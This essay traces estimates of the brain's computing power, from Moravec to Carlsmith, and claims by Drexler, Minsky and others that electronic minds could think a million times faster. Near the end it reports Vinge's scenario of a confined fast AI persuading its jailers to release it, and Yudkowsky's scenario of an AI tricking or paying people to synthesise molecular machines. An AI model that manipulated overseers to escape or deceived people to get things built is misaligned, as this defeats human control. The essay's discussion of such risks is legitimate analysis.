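Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he came to the question through computer vision. In the early 1970s he was writing programs that estimated depth from pairs of pictures. His laboratory's computer, a PDP-10 that ran about a million instructions per second (1 MIPS), was far too slow to do this as fast as human vision. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought such machines were already fast enough for human-level intelligence and that only the theory was missing.

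Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, made two estimates of how far computers fell short of the brain. The first was based on vision. The optic nerve has a million fibers, so he treated the eye as sending ten pictures a second, each with a million points. He supposed that the visual cortex applies about a thousand simple operations, such as sharpening, to each picture, which makes 10,000 whole-picture operations per second. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one of these, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He lowered the estimate to 100,000 PDP-10s for vision alone because a program can skip parts of a picture that don't matter.

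His other estimate was closer to von Neumann's method. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or quiet and able to change once per millisecond, which gives 40 trillion binary digits per second. For the PDP-10, he counted the choices open at each instruction and got at most 8.5 million digits per second. The brain's figure was nearly 5 million times larger, a ratio he rounded to a million.

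This estimate depends heavily on each neuron yielding one bit every millisecond. By Moravec's formula, a part yields less information when one outcome is much more likely than the other. A neuron that fires once a second is quiet in 999 milliseconds out of 1,000, so it yields about 11 bits per second instead of 1,000. The brain's lead then shrinks to about 50,000.

The 1976 essay also compares neurons with logic gates. A standard gate of the time changed state in 10 nanoseconds, 100,000 times faster than Moravec's neuron. He judged it 100 times less energy-efficient than a neuron, although his unrounded figures give a factor of only ten. He thought the newest gates were about as efficient as neurons. He suggested that a million gates, with a trillion digits of slower storage, might match the whole nervous system. Each gate would have to do the work of 40,000 neurons, one after another, much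 as McCulloch had imagined for vacuum tubes.

Moravec did not pursue this because he thought nobody could design such a machine within the next few years. Programming ordinary computers would be quicker, even though it wastes most of what their gates can do. From then on, he needed to know how many instructions per second it takes to do what the brain does.

Moravec expected a million dollars to buy enough computing power for this by 1986. But in the mid-1980s a 1-MIPS workstation cost about $10,000, so a million dollars bought 100 MIPS, a ten-thousandth of what he had forecast.

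McCarthy objected to the essay's whole approach in his *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence"* (1976). If computers lacked only speed, a slow one should be able to do the job slowly. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, just under two days, and a newer model could do it in nine hours. McCarthy said that brute-force vision should therefore already be demonstrable, and he doubted that existing ideas would produce human-level vision even with a billion times the power. The essay contains a partial answer, which is that researchers find good methods by trying many bad ones, and they can't do that if each test takes two days.

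### The retina as a yardstick

In his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec started instead from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Physiologists understood its function fairly well, and engineers had already written programs for a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the calculation as follows:

- The optic nerve carries a million signals, each reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the picture.
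- The retina processes about ten such pictures per second, so it makes 10 million detections per second.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimeters, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching it takes 100 trillion instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

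The speed of a neuron appears nowhere in this. Slow neurons matter only through the result, which is ten pictures a second.

The 1988 estimate was ten times lower. Moravec's *The Universal Robot* restates it as a billion computations per second for the retina and 10 trillion for the brain, the power of ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. *Mind Children* multiplied the retina's figure by 10,000, a compromise between the ratio of neurons and the ratio of volumes. Moravec later said that he had scaled by the number of neurons in 1988 and by volume in 1998. But with 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, scaling by neurons would give a multiplier of 1,000 and a total of only a trillion computations per second.

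The ratio of volumes is itself doubtful. The 1998 paper describes the retina as less than a centimeter square and half a millimeter thick. A human retina actually covers about 11 square centimeters and is around a quarter of a millimeter thick, so the brain is only about 5,500 times as large. Moravec also had a version based on weight, which the Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon* quotes. It gives the retina 0.02 grams of "processing circuitry", perhaps leaving out the light-sensitive cells, but these make up only about half of the tissue. The choice of multiplier changes the result a great deal:

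| How the retina is scaled up | Multiplier | Instructions per second for the brain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of neurons | 1,000 | 1 trillion |
| Volume, with the retina's measured size | 5,500 | 5.5 trillion |
| Compromise of 1988 | 10,000 | 10 trillion |
| Weight, with 0.02 grams for the retina | 75,000 | 75 trillion |
| Volume, as stated in 1998 | 100,000 | 100 trillion |

The figure for the retina is uncertain too. Ralph Merkle's *Brain limits* makes a similar calculation but assumes that each output is recomputed a hundred times a second instead of ten, which gives 10 billion operations per second for the retina. Merkle then multiplies by 100 to 10,000 and gets 1 trillion to 100 trillion operations per second for the brain.

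### Is the brain a large retina?

The journal that published the 1998 paper also printed an exchange between Moravec and his critics, *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). In it, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg argued that the retina is a poor sample of the brain because it is highly optimized, repetitive and has to be flat to work, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute more. He also preferred to scale by neurons, which gave him a multiplier of 1,000 to 10,000. He concluded that Moravec's total might be one or two powers of ten too small, but a smaller multiplier would mean that Moravec's total was too large.

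Moravec agreed that the retina was atypical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer equivalent for one. He defended using volume by arguing that evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, with the same material and energy. Natural selection should therefore favor computing per unit of volume. He admitted that the retina might be denser in computation than the rest of the brain, because it has to be thin and transparent, and that his estimate would then be too high. It could also be too low, if tissue free of that constraint had evolved better designs.

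Another participant, Paul Hughes, objected that Moravec treated neurons as simple on/off switches and ignored the protein structures inside them, which might raise the requirement at least a hundredfold. But Moravec estimated the computing power needed to reproduce the retina's edge and motion signals, which already reflect whatever happens inside its neurons, and a 1,000-MIPS computer can produce those signals. This answer to Hughes fails only if the retina does more than Moravec supposed, and later work suggests that it does. Some recent models that use artificial neural networks to reproduce the responses of retinal cells imply a higher requirement.

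Another difficulty is that Moravec's estimate assumes efficient code. Dividing 100 trillion instructions per second among 100 billion neurons gives each neuron 1,000, which Moravec acknowledged is probably too few to simulate a neuron that can send 1,000 precisely timed pulses per second. His estimate is for programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons achieves together, without imitating each cell. Engineers could write such a program for the retina because they knew what it does, but nobody knows this for most of the cortex. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that we may be able to find these shortcuts only after building a human-level machine by less efficient means. He took Moravec's figure as a lower bound and used 10¹⁷ operations per second for simulating every neuron.

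Sandberg based a different estimate on spikes. He divided the cortex into 100 million columns of neurons with 10¹⁴ links between them and assumed that each link carries 100 spikes per second, which makes 10¹⁶ operations per second. Moravec rejected the approach, although he had counted changes of state himself in 1976. He replied that the amount of switching needed for a result depends on how the parts are arranged, and that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it". He added that the brain's "very slow components" limit the methods it can use, while robots with fast serial processors can use a wider range. If so, a machine might need fewer operations than the brain to get the same result.

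### Kurzweil's and Carlsmith's estimates

Ray Kurzweil brought the neuron's speed back into the calculation. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he gave a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶, with Moravec's retina estimate at the bottom, and used the top of the range to be cautious. His 2012 foreword to von Neumann's book again describes neurons as slow, at about a hundred calculations per second, and credits von Neumann with seeing that the brain compensates by working in parallel.

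Kurzweil's 200 calculations per second is close to how fast a neuron can fire when strongly driven, which is faster than it usually fires. At an average of one spike per second, the same multiplication gives 10¹⁴ calculations per second, which matches Moravec's figure. This agreement is weak support for either estimate because it depends on counting each signal at a synapse as exactly one calculation.

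The most thorough study is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy with a background in philosophy, consulted more than thirty experts. He gave most weight to estimates based on modeling the brain's own mechanisms. If 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses each receive 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and each spike takes 1 to 100 operations to process, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, given the right software, and saw less than a 10 percent chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹.

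Carlsmith gave estimates like Moravec's less weight. It is unclear how much computing power is needed to fully reproduce what the retina does, and the retina differs from the rest of the brain.

The best evidence Carlsmith found for a much higher figure came from David Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers, which Carlsmith calculated would take about 20 billion operations per second, or 2 × 10²¹ for 100 billion neurons. But a smaller network might be enough, and predicting something can take far more computing than the thing itself can perform. Carlsmith gave the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but can't do a supercomputer's work.

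The brain's energy use sets a rough ceiling on its computing power. The thermodynamic minimum for erasing one bit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase no more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot perform more operations per second than that. Carlsmith thought the computing power needed to match the brain was unlikely to exceed this limit, though he did not consider the argument airtight.

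Copying a brain in detail could take much more computing than matching its abilities. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates for copying one, which are 10¹⁸, 10²² or 10²⁵ operations per second, depending on the level of detail. In 2018, Eric Drexler compared particular AI systems with the parts of the brain that do similar tasks, and estimated that matching the whole brain would take fewer than 10¹⁵.

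| Estimate | Operations per second | Method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | Retina |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Retina |
| Sandberg, 1998 | 10¹⁶ | Spikes between columns |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Connections and peak firing rate |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ | Detailed copy of a brain |
| Drexler, 2018 | Under 10¹⁵ | Comparison with AI systems |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | Spikes at synapses |

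Carlsmith's report still gives its 2020 range, with a general notice that some of its content may be outdated. Moravec's figure falls within that range, but the range spans a factor of 10,000, which is far too wide to confirm his figure.

### When the hardware arrived

In *Mind Children*, Moravec expected $10 million supercomputers to reach 10 trillion operations per second before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers to reach the same speed by 2030. The supercomputer prediction came true early. By 2004, as Moravec noted, Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations per second.

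Moravec predicted in 1998 that the largest supercomputers would exceed the higher target of 100 trillion operations per second within a decade, and that home computers would reach it before 2030. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 performed 1.5 trillion operations per second, according to Bostrom. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 100 trillion in 2005.

The forecast for home computers is harder to judge, because Moravec counted instructions on a general-purpose machine. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for games, went on sale in 2022 for $1,600, which is less than $1,000 in 1998 money. It can perform about 83 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers. *Structural estimates of human computation* gives a figure of 1.3 × 10¹⁵, but this is a peak rate for the 8-bit numbers that AI programs can use. By either figure the forecast was about right, though by the second the target was met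 several years early. But an ordinary desktop processor still completes only a few hundred billion instructions per second, hundreds of times too few. Parallel arithmetic brought Moravec's target within reach, and it suits the retina's job very well but doesn't speed up every program.

Moravec's forecast for memory was much less accurate. He allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 million megabytes. He was pleased that this came to one megabyte per MIPS, the usual ratio in computers. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, about 1/4,000 of Moravec's estimate.

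Kurzweil's more demanding target has not been met. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by about 2023, 15 times the RTX 4090's highest rating.

### Whether ability followed

Moravec expected the necessary hardware to arrive before machines that match people. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) predicted human-level intelligence by 2040 and machines that surpass us by 2050. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted a freely moving machine with a person's intellectual abilities by 2040. He also predicted that by 2010 there would be person-sized robots with roughly the mind of a lizard, able to dust and take out the garbage. In 2010, most home robots were small vacuum cleaners.

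It is too early to say whether the 2040 date is right, but progress has come in a different order than Moravec expected. He pictured human abilities as a landscape that rising computer power slowly floods. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and social interaction, locomotion and hand-eye coordination on the highest peaks. By 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, and language models had passed for people in typed conversation. Robots still lagged well behind people at handling unfamiliar objects.

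His evidence that ability grows with computing power came largely from his own field. At 1 MIPS, a vision program could track a white line. At 100 MIPS it could follow a road, and he expected 1,000 MIPS to be enough for a coarse sense of three-dimensional space. AI researchers had been stuck at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, which he thought explained why they had made so little progress.

Hanson, an economist who took part in the 1998 exchange, objected that if computing power is the main limit on progress, a funder should dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec worked through an example with a thousand researchers whose computers double in power each year and reach human level in year 20. Dismissing all but ten would give the rest human-level hardware by about year 14, but he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. He therefore accepted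 that computing power was the main limit only under the conditions of the time. Hanson also suspected that progress in vision and speech tracked computer speed because those fields needed an unusual amount of computing power, and that other fields were held back by a lack of knowledge instead. Moravec replied that intelligence needs both trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge.

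The computing power needed to play chess at a given standard depends heavily on the program. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Moravec rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took this as support for the retina estimate. But in 2009 the program Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a performance rating of about 2,900, above any rating Kasparov ever held. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions per second, less than a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. Deep Blue's speed is therefore weak evidence of the computing power of Kasparov's brain.

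The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet Carlsmith found that nobody had built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations, and computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle.

Language models fit Moravec's claim better, provided we count the computation used to train them. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 trillion operations per second to write ten tokens per second, a fiftieth of his figure of 100 trillion for the brain. Training it on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, at six per parameter per token. A computer performing 100 trillion operations per second would need 1,900 years to do this training.

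Moravec had foreseen the general arrangement, in which large computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in a robot, would learn from large sets of examples and copy the results into many cheaper machines. A factory computer of that size would train the model in just under two years. AI companies use much larger computers and finish in months, so the computing power that made these models possible was far greater than his estimate for a single brain.

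## Drexler and Minsky: minds a million times faster

Unlike Moravec, who asked how much computing a brain does, the engineer Eric Drexler asked how fast a machine built like a brain would think. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that made nanotechnology widely known, he estimated that an electronic copy of a brain could run at least a million times faster than the original. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made the same claim in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994) and added that such a machine might experience half a minute as a year. Earlier writers had weighed the speed of electronic parts against their number, size or power. Drexler gave his machine a part for every part of the brain, so he could apply the speed ratio between the parts to the whole mind. This works only if every delay in the brain shrinks by the same factor, which is harder to arrange than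 his calculation suggests.

### From switches and wires to a mind

In his chapter on thinking machines, Drexler wrote that synapses respond in thousandths of a second, while experimental electronic switches respond a hundred million times faster. Nerve signals travel at less than 100 meters per second, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster. A brain-like device needs both switches and wires, so the smaller ratio limits its speed advantage, and he concluded that it would run about a million times faster than a brain.

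Drexler then adjusted his estimate for size. He expected assemblers, hypothetical molecular machines that would build things by placing individual molecules, to fit a brain-like structure into less than a cubic centimeter. A human brain is about 1,400 cubic centimeters, so distances in the copy would be about 11 times shorter. This raised his estimate to more than ten million times the speed of a brain. He thought heat might force the average speed back down, and the machine he went on to describe was a million times faster than a brain.

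Some of these figures were measurements. Physiologists had timed synapses and nerves. A hundred-millionth of a millisecond, or 10 picoseconds, was close to the delay of the best laboratory transistors of the mid-1980s. Complete computers were much slower. Intel's 386 processor, launched in 1985, ran at 16 million steps per second, or 16,000 per millisecond. The cubic-centimeter brain and the assemblers that would build it were projections, and nobody has built either.

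Synapses also change as a brain learns, so Drexler imagined a mechanical computer and an assembler beside each electronic synapse to rebuild it in response to the signals passing through. If a real synapse takes ten minutes to grow, they would have 0.6 milliseconds to make the same change in a machine running a million times faster. Elsewhere in the chapter, Drexler expects molecular manipulators to make a million motions per second, or 600 in that time. That might be enough to adjust a switch, but hardly enough to build a new connection.

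### Signals in nerves and wires

Drexler used roughly the top speed of nerve signals, much as McCulloch and von Neumann had sometimes used top firing rates. Only thick fibers with an insulating sheath conduct at 100 meters per second, and they mostly run to and from the muscles and skin. Long insulated fibers inside the brain typically conduct at 5 to 10 meters per second, and thin uninsulated ones at less than 1.

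Signal speeds in hardware vary too. Signals travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light in a good cable or an optical fiber. On a chip, where wires are thin and signals need amplifiers along the way, 10 million meters per second is more typical.

| Path | Speed, meters per second | Time to cover 10 centimeters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thin uninsulated nerve fiber | 0.5 | 200 milliseconds |
| Long insulated fiber in the brain | 10 | 10 milliseconds |
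| Fastest nerve fiber | 100 | 1 millisecond |
| Long wire on a chip, with amplifiers | 10 million | 10 nanoseconds |
| Drexler's electronic signal | 100 million | 1 nanosecond |
| Cable or optical fiber | 200 million | 0.5 nanoseconds |

Drexler's ratio of a million compares a fast wire with a fast nerve. Signals travel more slowly in a chip's wires and in the brain's own long fibers, but the ratio between those two speeds is also a million.

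Shrinking the machine slows the signals in its wires, however. A typical axon in the cortex is about half a micron thick. Shrunk elevenfold, it would be about 45 nanometers across. A copper wire of that width and a centimeter long has a resistance *R* of around 200,000 ohms and a capacitance *C* of about 2 trillionths of a farad. Its delay is roughly 0.4*RC*, or 160 nanoseconds, compared with 0.1 nanoseconds at Drexler's signal speed. The matching 11-centimeter fiber in a brain takes about 11 milliseconds, so the wire is only 70,000 times faster. Amplifiers or thicker wires would solve most of this, but they would take more power and space. Short wires are hardly affected, because the delay grows with the square of the length.

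### Why the copy keeps the whole ratio

Suppose one switching element, a million times faster than a neuron, had to do the work of the brain's 86 billion neurons one at a time. Even if it needed only one action per neuron, it would run 86,000 times slower than the brain.

Drexler avoided this problem by keeping the brain's layout. Suppose neuron B fires 5 milliseconds after neuron A and sets off neuron C 5 milliseconds later. In a copy with every delay divided by a million, B fires 5 nanoseconds after A, and C fires 5 nanoseconds after B. The same events happen in the same order, so the copy reaches the same result a million times sooner. This is true however much of the thinking is serial, and the builder doesn't need to know how the brain solves problems. I think this is the best feature of the argument, because estimates like Moravec's depend on that knowledge.

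All the delays have to shrink by the same factor. If the switches speed up a hundred million times and the wires only a million times, signals that used to reach a neuron together may no longer do so, so the designer must slow the switches to match the wires. Chemicals that drift between cells also need an equally fast substitute, for which Drexler proposed messages between his tiny computers.

A builder also needs to know what each part does. Minsky thought it would be enough to reproduce the effects each part has on the others, since biological systems tend to be insensitive to the details of their smaller components. That is plausible, but researchers have had trouble simulating the roundworm *C. elegans* from its wiring diagram, which suggests that those effects are hard to find.

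### Fifteen megawatts in a coffee mug

A machine's power use is the energy per operation multiplied by the number of operations per second, so running the same computation a million times faster takes a million times the power unless each operation uses less energy. Drexler assumed that the energy per operation would stay the same. He took the brain's power as about 15 watts, which gave him 15 megawatts.

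Drexler pictured a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, full of cooling channels lined with circuits. Water enters under high pressure through a pipe as wide as the mug and leaves close to boiling, at three tons a minute. These figures are consistent with 15 megawatts of heat. Three American tons a minute is 45 kilograms per second, and 15 megawatts heats that much water from 20 degrees Celsius to 99. If the pipe is 8 centimeters wide, the water moves at about 9 meters per second, which is fast but possible.

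At 400 cubic centimeters, the mug would still give off nearly 40 kilowatts per cubic centimeter and use as much power as sixty of AMD's 2026 racks of AI chips. A block that size is not much smaller across than a brain, so it gains little from shorter wires. This is consistent with Drexler's drop from ten million to one million.

According to Drexler, the machine would do a year's engineering work every ten seconds. He was counting eight-hour days, and 2,920 hours divided by a million is 10.5 seconds. In that time it would use 44 kilowatt-hours, exactly what a 15-watt brain uses in 2,920 hours. Under his assumption a year of thought takes the same energy at any speed, so the difficulty lies in delivering the power and removing the heat:

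| Thinking speed-up | Power if each operation costs what it does in a brain | Power at a thousandth of that energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 15 kilowatts | 15 watts |
| 10,000 | 150 kilowatts | 150 watts |
| 1 million | 15 megawatts | 15 kilowatts |
| 10 million | 150 megawatts | 150 kilowatts |

Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) gave a much lower energy per operation. He calculated that molecular mechanical computers, which exist only as designs, could perform 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt. If a brain is equivalent to 10¹⁴ instructions per second, as Moravec estimated, a mind a million times faster would need 10 kilowatts. Drexler also estimated that a cooling system, likewise only a design, could remove 100 kilowatts from a cubic centimeter, more than twice the mug's heat output per cubic centimeter.

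We can repeat the calculation with existing chips. At one spike per second per neuron, the brain's synapses pass about 10¹⁴ signals per second, so a copy running a million times faster must handle 10²⁰. If each signal takes one multiplication and one addition, that requires about 43,000 of AMD's MI350P cards at their peak rate, drawing 26 megawatts, which is surprisingly close to Drexler's figure. But for each signal, a card must also read the synapse's strength from memory, and it can read only about 8 trillion four-bit numbers per second. Reading 10²⁰ strengths per second would take 12.5 million cards, drawing 7.5 gigawatts.

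Chips that kept each value next to the circuit that uses it would do far better, and would be more like Drexler's design. The cards are also too spread out, because a 5-millisecond delay in the brain becomes 5 nanoseconds in the copy, and light travels only 1.5 meters in that time.

### Experiments that cannot be hurried

Drexler accepted that experiments would delay fast engineering machines, but he expected the delays to be shorter than people might think. He argued that engineers test so much because ordinary materials are unpredictable. Nobody can predict, for example, how a new alloy will behave after ten million bends. The behavior of objects built to exact molecular specifications would be easier to calculate, he thought, so designers would test only when testing was faster or cheaper than calculating, or when they lacked some basic knowledge.

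He also expected experiments to speed up. Small things can move back and forth more often than large ones, because an arm a million times shorter has a millionth as far to go. Assemblers would build microscopic apparatus in minutes, and a machine could run a million experiments at once.

To a mind running a million times faster than ours, five minutes would be nine and a half years. The alloy test's ten million bends, at 50 per second, take 56 hours, which would be over 6,000 years of the machine's time.

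Wiener's point about the slowest part applies here. Suppose a project takes a person a year of thinking and one day of testing. The machine does the thinking in seconds and then waits a day for the test, so it finishes about 366 times faster. If the project needs ten one-day tests, each designed from the results of the last, the machine finishes only about 37 times faster. Running a million tests at once helps only if the tests don't depend on one another.

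How much this matters depends on the field. Mathematics and programming involve little or no waiting for physical processes, but testing whether a drug lengthens life takes years at any thinking speed. Drexler's subject, molecular engineering, suits his argument unusually well if the assemblers work. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* makes the same concession. It is an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on superintelligence, which assumes machines at least 10,000 times faster than people.

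### Minsky's half minute

Minsky wrote his essay for *Scientific American*. He had written the foreword to *Engines of Creation*, where he called its thinking "technically sound", and he supervised Drexler's doctorate, so his version is hardly independent support for Drexler's.

Minsky's argument is also much shorter than Drexler's, and it does not mention wires or heat. Minsky wrote that events in computer chips already happen millions of times faster than events in brain cells. He concluded that we could design our "mind-children", a phrase he took from Moravec, to think a million times faster than we do. A fast processor of 1994 ran at around 275 million steps per second, or 3.6 nanoseconds per step. Von Neumann's 5-millisecond recovery time is 1.4 million times as long as that, but a synaptic delay of half a millisecond is only 140,000 times as long. Minsky's "millions" is easier to defend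 for single transistors than for whole processors.

The inference depends on the rest of the essay, which is about replacing the brain piece by piece with manufactured parts. Minsky thought existing computers lacked dozens or hundreds of the ingredients of human thought, especially the ability to switch to another way of looking at a problem when the first one fails. His millionfold speed-up applied to machines built after we had learned what those ingredients are.

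Minsky says that half a minute might seem as long as a year to a machine that thinks a million times faster than we do, and an hour as long as a lifetime. A year has 31.6 million seconds, so it would take such a machine about 32 seconds. An hour would seem like 114 years, just under the 115 that Minsky gives as the limit of human life. An average life of 75 years would take 39 minutes.

| Time on an ordinary clock | At a million times human speed | At 10,000 times |
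| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | 11.6 days | 2.8 hours |
| 1 minute | 1.9 years | 6.9 days |
| 1 hour | 114 years | 1.1 years |
| 1 day | 2,700 years | 27 years |

Learning would also speed up if the machine were a faster copy of us. Minsky cites Thomas Landauer's finding that people retain no more than about two bits per second. At that rate, a person studying twelve hours a day would take four years to memorize Shakespeare's works, about 130 million bits. A machine a million times faster would need 65 seconds.

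To a machine thinking a million times faster than a person, someone speaking at 150 words per minute would seem to say one word every 4.6 days. Light would seem to travel at 300 meters per second, a little slower than sound travels in air, so two such machines at opposite ends of a city would notice a delay when they communicated.

### Earlier claims

The figure of a million predates Drexler. Arthur C. Clarke, the science fiction writer, published an essay on intelligent machines in *Playboy* in July 1961 and reprinted it the next year as "The Obsolescence of Man" in *Profiles of the Future*. He predicted that machines would become much more intelligent than their builders "as well as incomparably faster". He also warned that even machines less intelligent than people might escape human control through speed alone, an idea he took from Wiener.

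In the 1999 edition, which Arsov (2025) excerpts in *Quotes*, Clarke writes that electronic cells are already a million times swifter than living ones. He revised the book several times, so this sentence may be later than 1961, although the figure would have suited the transistors of that time. Clarke argued that a computer as powerful as a brain might need fewer parts and fit in a matchbox, because "speed can often be traded for size". Von Neumann had warned about this trade. Drexler instead kept all the parts and used the extra speed to make thought faster.

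The statistician I. J. Good also discussed the speed advantage of computers in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which grew out of talks he began giving in 1962. He is better known for his argument in that paper that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good thought the advantage of machines was speed and accuracy in routine calculation, and that of people was imagination. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be highly parallel, and did not think fast pulses would be enough.

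In Robert Forward's 1980 novel *Dragon's Egg*, creatures on a neutron star live and think a million times faster than humans because their bodies run on nuclear reactions instead of chemical ones. Drexler's 1986 book seems to be the first to derive that figure for an electronic mind from measured speeds of nerves, switches and wires, though an earlier derivation could easily exist in a magazine or a conference talk.

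### Objections and Drexler's later views

Critics at the time mostly attacked the assemblers. The journalist Simson Garfinkel wrote in *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990) of a "cult of Nanotechnology" and described *Engines of Creation* as something like its manifesto. The chemist Richard Smalley later argued that no mechanical fingers could be small enough, or let go cleanly enough, to put atoms where Drexler wanted them. Molecular technology has since developed mostly through chemistry and biology, and it looks little like his rigid machines. This counts heavily against the sapphire mug but less against the speed ratio, since ordinary chipmaking has produced transistors that switch as fast as his argument needed.

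Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, accepted the speed but questioned its value. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weakly" superhuman. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might never arrive at a human insight, even after many years. This objection doesn't weaken Drexler's example of the engineer, because a human mind with centuries to work on a problem can obviously do a great deal. But it does show that speeding up a mind multiplies the ability it already has, which is no evidence that it could solve problems the original never could.

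Vinge nevertheless thought speed was dangerous. Drexler had hoped people could confine advanced AI systems and check their results before using them. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked up by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over a few years, the prisoner would surely come up with advice that looked helpful but led to release. Five years for the prisoner would be less than three minutes for the jailers.

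Drexler later moved away from the idea of a single fast mind. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that advanced AI would more likely consist of many services, each built for a limited task, than of one agent resembling a person. Such systems can be very fast, but they don't copy a brain, so their speed has to be measured on each task rather than inferred from the ratio of transistor speed to neuron speed.

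## Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Soares: from clock rates to fast minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Nate Soares brought the comparison of neurons with switching elements into the debate about the dangers of AI. In Bostrom's version, which is the best known, neurons fire up to about 200 times per second (200 hertz) and processors run at about 2 billion steps per second (2 gigahertz), so the processor is ten million times faster. Yudkowsky and Soares divided a ratio of that size by 1,000 to allow for the work behind each spike, and concluded that machines could do human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster than people. An allowance of 1,000 steps is roughly right for the work one neuron does, but much too small to cover the time that existing AI chips spend fetching data.

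### A millionfold brain

Yudkowsky, who later co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published his first essay on the subject in 1996, when he was 17. A later version, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (2001), opens by arguing that the two-year doubling of computing speeds would accelerate once AI systems do the research. If AI researchers need two years for one doubling, they need only one year for the next, because they run on hardware twice as fast. The one after that takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which time the speed would have passed every limit.

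The essay assumes that chip designers spend all their time thinking and none waiting for factories. Leitl (1996) disputed the doubling itself on the Extropians mailing list. He thought computers were already close to saturation, and that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can read stored data, was hardly rising. He was too early about saturation, as clock rates rose nearly twentyfold more before levelling off in 2004, but slow memory turned out to be the main weakness of later speed comparisons. Yudkowsky has since called everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

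Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), where he lists the brain's "characteristic speed of 200Hz" among the features that language and science never changed. To work out how much faster a brain could be, he used more extreme figures. The fastest neurons fire 1,000 times a second, and ordinary processors already ran at more than a million times that rate. The fastest axons carry signals at 150 meters per second, and the speed of light would allow signals to travel up to two million times faster. Each synaptic operation uses about 15,000 attojoules (an attojoule is 10⁻¹⁸ joules), which is 5 million times the thermodynamic minimum of 0.003 attojoules per bit. He concluded that it would be "physically possible" to build a brain that computes a million times as fast without making it smaller or colder.

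The energy figure leaves a smaller margin than it seems to. A brain running a million times faster on the same power would have 0.015 attojoules for each synaptic operation, enough to erase five bits. Multiplying two four-bit numbers takes dozens of logic gates, most of which normally erase information. Yudkowsky ruled out reversible computing, which avoids erasure, so his machine would probably need more power than a brain, as Drexler's did.

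Yudkowsky also answered the objection that a fast mind would be harmless because it has to act through slow human hands. He imagined an AI that solves protein folding, emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, and pays or tricks someone to get the products mixed. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine, which the AI uses to build better ones. He guessed that the whole sequence might take a week. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, the technology writer Kevin Kelly has made an objection similar to the one Yudkowsky answered, that faster thought would soon have to wait for slower processes.

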